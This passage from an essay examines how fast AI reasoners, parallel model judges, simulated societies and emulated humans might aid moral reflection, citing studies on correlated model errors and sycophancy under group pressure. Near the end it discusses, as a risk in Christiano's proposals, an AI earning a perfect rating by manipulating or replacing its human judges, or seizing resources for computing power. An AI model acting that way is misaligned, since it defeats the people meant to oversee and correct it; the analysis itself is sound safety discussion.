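AI systems have access to many such reports. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an AI without pleasure or pain might fail to see why they matter, but expects it to pick up human intuitions from its training data. Current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. This reply works best for experiences that many people have had and written about. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard had long been interested in the ethics of abortion, but found most of the philosophical literature dissatisfying once she was pregnant herself. An AI that learned about pregnancy only from that literature would inherit its gaps, but one that also learned from the many pregnant women who have described their experiences might do better than most philosophers. An AI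 could not learn in this way about experiences that nobody has had, because no text describes them.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building conscious AI for moral reflection if consciousness turns out to be necessary. Such an AI might know pleasure and pain firsthand, but it wouldn't know what it is like to be old or to raise a child just by being conscious. Its developers would also have to know that they had succeeded in making it conscious, and to justify making a being suffer so that it could judge suffering.

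### One adviser, many lives

A conscious reasoner could try to learn by living many different lives and comparing them. Sobel objected to this idea in 1994, in an article on theories that define a person's good by what a fully informed version of them, or adviser, would want. According to a forum post co-written by crazy88, his argument starts from the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad, or make the adviser so used to an ideal existence that they thought the ordinary person would be better off dead.

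Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's objection that a fully informed adviser would have no point of view of its own. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser able to appreciate both fully would have to be so changeable that it would lack the stable personality needed to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati never proves such an adviser impossible. He also notes that her argument applies only to advisers who know everything about the options, not to those who know as much as they are capable of knowing.

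Gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument also assumes the adviser must never be wrong. A theory that defines what is good for people may need a perfect adviser, but a project meant only to produce useful advice does not. Such a project could, as crazy88's post proposes, simulate many versions of a person who develop along different paths, then let them vote and trade. None of them would have lived every life, so they might misjudge one another's. The result would also depend on who got a vote, since a randomly chosen group could be full of people whose lives had driven them mad.

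A project could measure how much the order in which people experience two lives affects which one they prefer. Twenty ways of life make 190 pairs, so 380 simulated people could live through every pair in both orders. If each life lasted 50 years and the simulation ran 1,000 times faster than real time, this would take about five weeks. If people preferred the same life whichever they lived first, Sobel's worry about bias would be much weaker for that pair. If most preferred whichever life came first, the project would have no neutral comparison. But if the simulated people are conscious, some of them would spend 50 years in a terrible life to provide the data.

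### Living under an ideal

In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living", in which people would be free to test ways of life in practice as long as they did not injure others. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) describes Elizabeth Anderson's interpretation of this idea. Her main example is Mill himself, whose father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's principles. Mill later went through a mental crisis that those principles gave him no way to remedy. In Anderson's view, a conception of the good has to help people understand themselves, including why they fell into a crisis and how they recovered, and Bentham's conception failed to do this.

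One man's crisis is weak evidence against a moral theory, since it could have had other causes and another pupil might have thrived. In Ryan Muldoon's version of the idea, which Schliesser also discusses, groups rather than one person provide the evidence, as people with different values learn over time how to live together as well as what makes a life good.

Anderson thinks reasoning cannot replace such trials. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she says that people often deliberate carefully about a big decision and still regret it. She calls judging an imaginary case "simulated deliberation" and trusts it even less, because nobody expects to face the case. One of her examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which people grow from seeds that drift in through windows and take root in carpets. Anderson replies that such a society would differ so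 much from ours that we have no idea what moral rules would make sense there. The same could be true of the distant futures that fast reasoners would have to judge.

Anderson draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that a value judgment is roughly a prediction that if you try something, you will like it (*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Arguments can make the prediction plausible, but people have to act on it to find out whether it is true. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she adds that looking at how a society changed its norms can help us tell whether the change was progress without assuming that our own values are right. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new ones are better.

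A trial can mislead, though, if the person running it also shapes the participants. Robert Owen presented his Scottish mill village, New Lanark, as an experiment that had proved his principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". The village was very profitable, but Schliesser notes that Owen shared neither his methods nor his data and had the villagers taught his principles from an early age. The villagers' approval would have shown little about whether people raised differently could live happily under those principles.

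Simulated societies would give a project even more control than Owen had. Their advantage is speed. At 1,000 times real speed, a 50-year trial takes about 18 days. They could show how known factors interact, such as how a popular housing rule leads to a shortage after 30 years. But a simulated trial contains only what its builders thought to include or what their data captured. If loneliness is missing from both, nobody in the simulated town will be lonely. Real trials are valuable partly because they include causes nobody has thought of.

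More realistic inhabitants might react in ways the builders hadn't foreseen, but they would also be more likely to be conscious. Suppose a project simulates 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each, and a tenth of the towns turn out miserable. If the inhabitants can suffer, a million people will have had bad lives. Mill wanted to leave such experiments to people who chose to try them, and the inhabitants of a simulation would not have chosen to be there. Speed would also make them harder to protect. If the simulation ran 1,000 times faster than real time, a human supervisor who slept for eight hours would miss eleven months of their lives.

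### Those who cannot complain

Anderson believes moral principles are those everyone could accept together, so she thinks finding them requires evidence of what people actually accept or reject, such as slaves' escapes. A fast reasoner could try to predict objections from existing texts, but powerful people tend to write more of those texts. An AI trained mainly on slaveholders' books could have predicted few objections from slaves.

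However slowly people reflect, they would get no testimony from chickens or from people who will never exist, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that makers could design digital minds never to complain. AI might still help with chickens by studying their behaviour, their physiology and the conditions they choose, which may reveal suffering that people have overlooked. A person who never exists leaves no such evidence, so decisions about creating people depend on moral argument. Digital minds could testify, but their testimony would be unreliable. They might say they enjoy serving people, and it might even be true, but they would say so because their makers wanted them to, so asking more of them, or asking them faster, would only produce the same answer.

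The conscious AI that Bentham's Bulldog suggests building could also have this problem. If its developers trained it to be cheerful about its work, its reports would be poor evidence of whether the work harmed it.

### Keeping moral skill in practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral abilities that people no longer use. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares it to people losing their sense of direction through constant use of GPS. Vallor thinks people learn to act well through repeated practice, which includes working out what is morally important in each situation. If they simply follow an AI's advice, they may do the right thing but be unable to keep doing it without the AI. People who lose their sense of direction can learn another useful skill, but Vallor thinks nothing else makes up for losing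 the ability to act justly and compassionately.

Landes and colleagues propose AI advisers that inspire people rather than act as authorities. A "Socratic" adviser would question users about their reasons instead of telling them what to do. If users work through those reasons themselves, their conclusions don't depend on trusting the adviser. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after watching AI play. But Go players can tell from their results whether they have improved, and people rarely get such clear feedback on their moral decisions.

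Socratic advice would probably preserve people's skills, but it gives up most of the speed. Landes and colleagues accept that inspiration can teach people only what they have the patience, knowledge and ability to work out. If a fast process takes a thousand subjective years to reach a conclusion, most people will be able to follow only a small part of the reasoning and will have to trust the rest. They could still stay in practice by making everyday moral decisions themselves and using fast reasoning for a few very large questions. They would get little practice with the large questions, but that is already the case.

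### Deciding whether to abolish ageing

Suppose a society can stop ageing with a treatment that people have to repeat every year. People who take it still die from accidents and infections, at a rate of one in 1,000 a year. The society has to decide whether to make the treatment available to everyone.

Reasoning could settle much of this in advance. The table compares two societies with stable populations, one where everyone lives to 80 and one where nobody ages.

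| | Everyone lives to 80 | Nobody ages |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan | 80 years | 1,000 years |
| Births a year per 1,000 people | 12.5 | 1 |
| Share of people under 20 | 25% | 2% |
| Time until newcomers make up half the population | 40 years | about 690 years |

If the number of births didn't fall, the population would roughly double in a century and eventually reach 12.5 times its original size. We can therefore tell without a trial that the society would have to choose between far fewer children and far more people. Reasoning could also test arguments for consistency. For instance, someone who opposes the treatment because death is natural but wants to cure cancer would have to explain the difference. The table also suggests that moral changes that depend on younger generations replacing older ones would take centuries, so the society might want to limit how long anyone can hold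 office.

Nobody knows what it is like to be healthy at 300. Eighty-year-olds can say how their lives have changed since they were 40, but this may be a poor guide to the next two centuries. Paul discusses a similar choice, in which Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. Your vampire friends recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want. People who had lived for 300 years might also recommend such a long life because those years had changed them. The first volunteers would probably be unusual too, perhaps more afraid of death than most people, so their satisfaction might not predict everyone else's.

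A 90-year-old who starts the treatment now will reach 200 in 110 years. A simulated person could live 200 years in 73 days, but the result would depend on the builders' guesses about how a brain copes with two centuries of memories. Simulating whole societies would require further guesses, such as whether people who had held power for centuries would ever hand it to younger people.

Some of the people affected could testify now, including those dying of old age. Young people born into the ageless society could complain later, but people under 20 would be only 2 per cent of the population. Those never born because of lower birth rates could not complain at all. With so few children and no elderly parents, far fewer people at any time would be caring for a dependent, and people might lose some of the patience and sympathy that caring teaches. It is hard to predict how much they would lose without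 trying such a society.

Because people have to repeat the treatment, the society could allow it for a few decades, review the results and let anyone stop. That would give the society time to gain some of the experience that reasoning cannot supply, although the people already alive would be reluctant to vote for their own ageing. Waiting for complete evidence before allowing the treatment would be less reversible, because many people would die of old age in the meantime.

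## Long chains of reasoning and many parallel reasoners

A million reasoners who each think for one day do as much thinking as one reasoner who thinks for a million days (about 2,740 years), but their longest chain of reasoning is a day long. How much this matters depends on how much moral reflection has to happen in sequence and how much the million reasoners differ from one another.

### Work that extra reasoners cannot shorten

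*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. Several people can work on an easy puzzle at once because many of its blanks don't depend on each other, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so extra people mostly have to wait. A set of easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the set.

Formally, they call a problem *parallel* if a circuit of manageable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Any other problem is *inherently serial*. The label describes a problem in general, so many real cases may still have shortcuts. A rough answer may also be available much sooner than an exact one. Nobody has defined moral reflection precisely enough to classify it.

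Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove that voting cannot always replace a long chain of reasoning. In one of their tasks, a reasoner is given two separate paths and must find which of two end points is on the same path as the starting point, examining only one point at a time. If each path has 1,000 links, a reasoner that examines 999 points can always find the answer. One that examines 499 has exactly a 50 per cent chance, however it chooses them, and a vote among a million such reasoners has the same chance. Language models showed the same pattern on a related task, where they sometimes needed a great many extra attempts to make up for a slightly shorter chain of reasoning.

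The short reasoners in this proof work alone, and they would do much better if they could combine their results. Each could join two neighbouring links into one longer link, others could then join those, and ten rounds would cover 1,000 links. So a large group can sometimes shorten a long chain, but it has to divide the work and put the pieces back together rather than just vote.

### Amdahl's law

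The earlier calculation about Britain's antislavery campaign was an application of *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share *s* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. However large *k* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*s*.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a thousand-year reflection has to happen at human speed, for example because people insist on a five-year review after every subjective century. The reflection would then take at least 50 years however much AI was used, a speed-up of at most 20 times.

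| Share of the thousand years that waits for humans | Time needed if the rest goes 1,000 times faster | Time needed if the rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 years | 100 years |
| 5% | 51 years | 50 years |
| 1% | 11 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 2 years | 1 year |
| None | 1 year | None |

Even with infinitely fast machines, people could spend no more than about nine hours on each subjective year if the process had to finish in one calendar year. The reasoners could work out in advance what follows from every possible outcome of ten yes-or-no reviews, which takes only 1,024 branches, but people would still need five years for each review.

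The law assumes a fixed amount of work. If the reasoners kept working during the reviews, they could complete 50,000 subjective years in those 50 years, so slow human review doesn't have to make the reflection shallow. But each review would then have to cover 5,000 subjective years of argument.

The thinking itself can also include steps that must be done in order, which adding more reasoners doesn't speed up. Suppose that, of the thousand years, 50 are spent waiting for humans, 250 on steps that each depend on the one before, and 700 on work that can be divided among reasoners. A million reasoners working at human speed would finish in about 300 years. If they also thought 1,000 times faster, they would finish in just over 50.

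Adding chips makes it easy to run more reasoners but does little to make each one faster. If the extra chips are used to let each system reason for longer, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, the reasoning takes more calendar time unless each step also gets faster. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend investing in processors that are faster at sequential work, as well as in more processors.

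### When a million judges count as ten

The Marquis de Condorcet published a result in 1785 that makes large numbers look more useful. His *jury theorem* says that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, so it is of little use to an antirealist except on questions of fact or logic.

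The independence condition means that one juror's mistake gives no reason to expect the same mistake from another. Copies of one AI clearly fail this condition, because whatever in its training misled one copy probably misled the rest.

Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, so that *r* is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The average of *n* judges' errors then has a variance (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. With *m* independent judges, the variance would be 1/*m* times that of a single judge. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent judges:

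*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a million judges with *r* = 0.1, this is 1,000,000 divided by about 100,001, or almost exactly ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges take part.

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as | A million judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
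| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 1,000 judges to 1,000,000 adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent judge. A project would gain much more by lowering the correlation to 0.01 than by adding any number of copies.

### How alike language models are

The last two correlations in the table come from experiments. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model. Nine independent judges with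 the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. On 51 of the 1,000 items, no model gave the right answer, so no weighting of their votes could have produced it. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.46. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators count as four to six independent judges, about twice as good as the models.

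More capable models can be more accurate but also more alike in their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on five much weaker models were equivalent to 3.5. Retraining the same model with a different random seed doesn't make its errors independent, since the errors of two judges trained this way had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

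Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. The majority of the three strongest models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed group. A mixed group makes more mistakes, but its members are more likely to disagree about them, which gives people a reason to recheck the answer.

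If one AI grades the others, it may approve the mistakes it shares with them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own developer, because the judges marked an answer correct when they had made the same error.

In ethics, models may also give a narrower range of reasons than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared how human annotators and several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, answered 500 moral questions. When a question asked whether an action was wrong, the humans and models also chose which principles it violated, such as honesty or fairness. Overlap was measured as the number of principles two respondents both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. It averaged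 0.42 between humans and 0.69 between those three models, although the models agreed on verdicts only slightly more often than the humans did. A thousand such models might therefore find fewer distinct objections to a proposal than a much smaller group of people would.

### Dividing a moral question among many minds

A project could give each reasoner a different piece of a question instead of collecting votes on the whole question. In Paul Christiano's version, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. *Factored cognition* is the more general idea of breaking a hard question into small ones that separate workers can answer without knowing the whole question.

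Suppose each person in such a tree works for one hour in total and asks ten questions, and the tree has six levels below the first person. It then contains 1,111,111 people, who together do about 127 years of work. How long the first person waits for an answer depends on whether each person can ask all ten questions at once.

| How each person asks the ten questions | Time until the final answer |
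|---|---|
| All at the same time | 7 hours |
| Five first, then five more after reading the answers | 127 hours |
| One at a time, each after reading the last answer | 127 years |

If each question depends on the answer to the last, dividing the work saves no time. Errors are also a problem, because if one answer in a hundred is wrong, the tree contains about 11,000 wrong answers. Since the helpers are all copies of one person, a copy asked to check an answer may repeat the mistake.

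Many moral questions have parts that reasoners can work on in parallel. Thousands of them could study how legal euthanasia has worked in different countries, test a principle against different cases, or search old books for objections. But weighing what they find is harder to divide. For example, a promise matters less if someone extracted it by threats, and perhaps more if other people have since relied on it. A reasoner can't judge well how much the promise matters without considering the whole situation, which is most of the original task.

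Consistency is also hard to judge one belief at a time. Carlsmith's Giovanni had three conflicting beliefs, about the drowning child, the distant child and whether the two cases differ. If three groups each examined one of these beliefs, they might approve all three. Voting can have the same result. If three reasoners each reject a different belief, each belief wins two to one, and the group ends up with a contradictory view that none of its members holds. Someone has to consider the beliefs together, and giving one up may change what that person thinks about charity or property, which may lead to further changes.

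Checking a long argument in pieces is risky because each checker can be right to feel confident about their own step even when the whole argument is probably unsound. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound.

### Comparing simulated civilizations

Wei Dai has suggested a way to use large numbers of reasoners without breaking up long chains of thought. He imagines someone who has enormous computing power but trusts neither their own philosophical judgment nor their AI's. This person could simulate a wide variety of civilizations, let each do its own philosophy, and compare the conclusions.

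The person would not read the results at first, because some arguments might be persuasive for bad reasons. Simple programs would search a secure database and count how many civilizations believed they had solved ethics, how many distinct groups their answers formed, and whether certain kinds of civilization tended towards certain answers. The person could then decide which arguments seemed safe enough to read. Wei Dai thinks even very wise civilizations would want such a check, since a million simulations might use few resources compared with the universe that a philosophical error could waste.

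One objection is that anyone who trusts an AI to pick out good reasoning could ask it for ten thousand years of philosophy in a style they approve of. Wei Dai replies that this would not reveal the same patterns. He also worries that he is too biased to be a good starting point for working out what a wiser version of himself would think.

The totals would depend heavily on which civilizations the project chose to simulate. Suppose 90 per cent of city-dwelling civilizations reach conclusion A, but only 20 per cent of nomadic ones do. If the simulations include equal numbers of each, 55 per cent of all civilizations reach A, but if four-fifths are nomadic, only 34 per cent do. The difference between the two kinds of civilization is more informative because it doesn't depend on the mixture. It would at least show that the conclusion was connected with a way of life.

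Simulated civilizations may also be less independent than they look. If the same AI designed them all, its assumptions about how minds work would affect every one of them. With a correlation of 0.1, a million civilizations would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. The comparison would also be slow. At 1,000 times normal speed, a civilization that needed 10,000 years to develop its philosophy would take ten calendar years. If its inhabitants could suffer, their suffering would be a far more serious drawback than the computing power required.

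### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Experiments on language models show that the better use of computing power depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B, a fairly small model, on tasks with many steps. A majority vote among several short attempts helped only a little, much less than step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens.

Two other studies support making more attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small models on mathematics problems with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Several separate chains of thought gave about 22 per cent higher accuracy than making one chain continue after the model would have stopped. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that models gained more from comparing several answers or reviewing their own than from a larger thinking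 budget. These results are compatible with the first, because a model needs enough steps to get through the problem, but making it continue after it has finished may only make a good answer worse.

Long chains can also get stuck. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly improve their own answers to mathematics and game problems. They looked for *attractors*, sets of answers that a model rarely leaves once it has reached them. Across 27 combinations of model, method and test, an average of 53.8 per cent of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. The method most prone to this pooled twelve answers at a time and used them to write the next twelve, and 61 to 89 per cent of its runs entered an attractor that early.

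Switching repeatedly between two different models reduced the rate by 21 percentage points on average. It also correctly answered 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of separate attempts did. The equivalent in a reflection process would be passing a line of argument between reasoners with different training, so that one could question what another had stopped questioning.

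There is much less evidence about longer reasoning on moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, with reasoning mode on and then with it off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the ethical theory the model said it was using, in 9 to 19 per cent of cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but this may be due to chance.

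These models did very little extra thinking. Claude used an average of 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Madur's results are therefore almost no evidence about reflection that lasts for subjective years. They suggest that a model that reasons briefly often gives a new justification for the same verdict.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily remove biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases, including *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they happen to have seen. Anchoring was as strong at the highest level of reasoning as with no reasoning, although a small change to the prompt did affect it.

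### Groups of models discussing dilemmas

Models in a group can move away from their first answers even when they are all copies of one model. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model answered alone, then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds.

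On dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable than a model on its own did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. All six models shifted this way, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly on dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

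Human groups shift the same way, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models' reasons varied. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results. Since discussion pushes the groups in one direction, averaging over even a million of them would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the shift.

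The format of a discussion also affects the moral judgments models reach. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent.

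But when the models responded in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. Researchers who used only one format could easily have mistaken GPT-4.1's stubbornness, or its compliance, for a considered response to the arguments.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested group pressure more directly, using 78 moral dilemmas. One copy of a model gave its judgment, then read arguments from three other copies whose positions the experimenters had assigned. When all three disagreed with the first copy, the five stronger models gave up their first answer in 41.5 per cent of trials and the two weaker ones in 91.5 per cent. When at least one of the three agreed with it, the stronger models on average became more confident in their first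 answer. Because the positions were assigned, the opponents' unanimity was no evidence that they were right, but it still changed many answers.

Another of their experiments is relevant to long chains, in which a reasoner has to rely on notes about its earlier conclusions. Wang and Koch told models, falsely, that they had previously given an answer they did not favour. The five newer models adopted that answer in 12 to 42 per cent of trials. In about a quarter to a half of the trials where they had switched, they kept the new answer even after reading an argument for their real first choice. A reasoner could likewise keep an early mistake from its notes even after reading a good argument against it.

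Stronger models may resist good arguments as well as bad pressure. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. When the simulated jurors took no vote at the start, only a group of Llama models reached an acquittal, in one of three runs. Three runs are far too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a generally capable model may not be open to persuasion.

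### From checkable answers to moral ones

Rance and colleagues counted a mathematics or game problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. If only the fortieth of 60 attempts succeeds, an answer key or a proof checker can find it. On a moral question with no answer key, the fortieth attempt might contain the best argument, but a majority vote would discard it if most attempts reached a different answer. So the gains from making many attempts carry over only partly to moral questions, unless people read the unusual answers as well as the common ones.

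The tendency to get stuck probably carries over better, since it seems to come from models reusing their earlier reasoning, whatever the subject. It would also be harder to notice than in mathematics, where a wrong answer fails a test, because a moral view that stays the same for fifty rounds can look like a settled conviction.

Findings about debates on factual questions may not apply to moral ones. Wang and Koch found that models were less willing to adopt a moral position the further it was from their own, but this pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions. They used only 17 factual questions, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, an AI that readily accepts correction in science might still dismiss a moral view because it is unfamiliar.

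The experiments also don't show how long chains of moral reasoning need to be. Most used short dilemmas with a few possible verdicts, and models weaker than today's best. A more useful test would give one open moral question to many reasoners for a subjective day, to fewer for a subjective month and to a handful for a subjective year. People could then check whether the longest chains produced important arguments that all the short ones missed. If they did not, a project could rely more on many parallel reasoners, provided they differed enough for the additional reasoners to be useful.

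## Emulated humans as deliberators

An emulation of a 50-year-old nurse would remember growing up, falling ill and sitting with dying patients. It would also start its reflection from her values without anyone having to write them down. Other fast reasoners would have to learn about such experiences and values from texts. Emulation could also keep the values a reflection started from available for later, because, as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out, it could preserve entire human minds, and people could ask them much later what they thought of a new choice.

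The other attraction of emulated deliberators is their speed. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy run by emulations, most of which think about 1,000 times faster than humans. Its chapter *Scales* estimates how much faster they could go. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. A computer that needed 10,000 of the fastest known circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires would still be about a million times faster than the neuron, though energy and cooling costs might favour a lower speed.

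*Fast Em Bosses* predicts that, up to roughly that limit, thinking twice as fast will cost about twice as much. One emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore cost about as much as 1,000 running at human speed, so a project that needs long chains of reasoning could use one fast emulation instead of many slower ones at no extra cost.

### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used an emulated human to define an AI's goal. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI. He offered it as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The construction has four steps:

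1. Collect detailed data on one person's brain. Define *H* as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Nobody could carry out so large a search, but a definition only has to say what the search is.
2. Define *T*, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time.
3. Imagine *H* using *T* for as long as *H* likes. *H* could make a comfortable place to work, create colleagues and simulate whole worlds.
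4. *H* eventually outputs a single number. This number, *U*, is what the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The AI's behaviour can affect the number because *H* has enough computing power to simulate the AI and see what it does. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, Christiano adds that the emulated people could watch the AI reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it. An AI that aims for a high *U* should therefore do whatever it expects *H* would approve of after that deliberation.

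As with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, nobody has to go through the deliberation. The AI reasons about what the program would output, much as a mathematician can prove something about a calculation too long to perform. For example, it might conclude early on that torturing people would get a low score, without knowing the rest of *H*'s ethics. Christiano defined the goal this indirectly so that people facing a possible catastrophe could work on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

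One commenter doubted that an AI could make such predictions. Suppose the definition contained only a *cryptographic hash* of the brain data (a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original) and an instruction to start by searching for data that matched it. Mathematically, the goal would be the same. People could still guess that *H* would disapprove of torture, but an AI that had only the definition could not. So humans being able to predict *H*'s verdict doesn't mean that the AI can. Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter wondered how people would answer, since they cannot formally define torture either.

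An AI might also do great damage while still learning what it was supposed to value. Another commenter worried that it might consume the world's resources to get more computing power, which would help it predict *U*. A third suggested that *H* and its companions might discover that their real values were largely selfish. They would then tell the AI to look after them, and the biological humans outside would get nothing. Christiano acknowledged that *H* would soon notice that no real computer is infinitely powerful and infer that it was in a hypothetical situation, which might change its views about how much hypothetical people matter.

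### Real people who deliberate and then judge

Christiano later moved from hypothetical deliberators to real ones. In his newer version, an AI keeps people safe, gathers resources and preserves options for them, and lets them deliberate however they like. After a very long time, they review everything the AI did and rate it from −1 to 1, where 0 means nothing morally relevant happened. The AI tries to earn a high rating from the start. It can predict that people will probably be glad to be alive, free and well supplied, even without knowing what they will eventually value.

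This asks the AI to predict people much like those it already knows. But unlike in the 2012 version, where the AI could not affect *H*, here it is in the same world as its judges, so it could earn a perfect rating by manipulating them or replacing them with accomplices.

Christiano's tentative solution is to have people also judge each short step of their own development. Every hour, for example, they would look at the person they had become and estimate what percentage of what they valued had been lost. The AI's score is the final rating, which in this version runs from 0 to 100 per cent, multiplied by the share retained in each hour. A single hour in which the AI replaces someone with an accomplice therefore brings the whole score down to about zero.

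The formula is extremely sensitive to small losses. A thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours, so if people lost one part in a million every hour, only about 0.02 per cent would remain. To keep 90 per cent, the average loss would have to be below one part in 80 million per hour. Nobody can judge their own character that precisely. Christiano himself expected many problems with this way of combining the numbers.

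The hourly judgement also works only if people can recognise tampering, which requires them to understand whatever the AI understands about how it could influence them. Even honest judges may have a reason not to report an early mistake. If the AI treats a bad rating as a reason to have taken a different path, reporting the mistake in effect favours a history in which those judges never exist.

In this version people reflect in real time, although the AI can begin acting on its predictions immediately. Christiano agreed that most of these people would probably become emulations eventually, partly for the speed. His later proposal therefore faces the practical difficulties of emulated deliberators, as does any project that sets out to run them.

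### Choosing the people and keeping them sane

The 2012 version starts from one person's brain. Commenters asked what would happen if that person were a fool, or Hitler. A project could choose a thoughtful and kind person, but the people choosing would then settle part of the moral question themselves. It could instead emulate a large random sample of humanity, which would include some cruel people and many with no interest in philosophy.

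The technology may further limit the choice of deliberators. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the earliest deliberators would be people who were willing to die for the chance of being emulated. He also expects competition for jobs to fill the emulated population mostly with copies of about a thousand people who are as able and driven as Olympic medallists or billionaires, so deliberators recruited from that population would include many workaholics.

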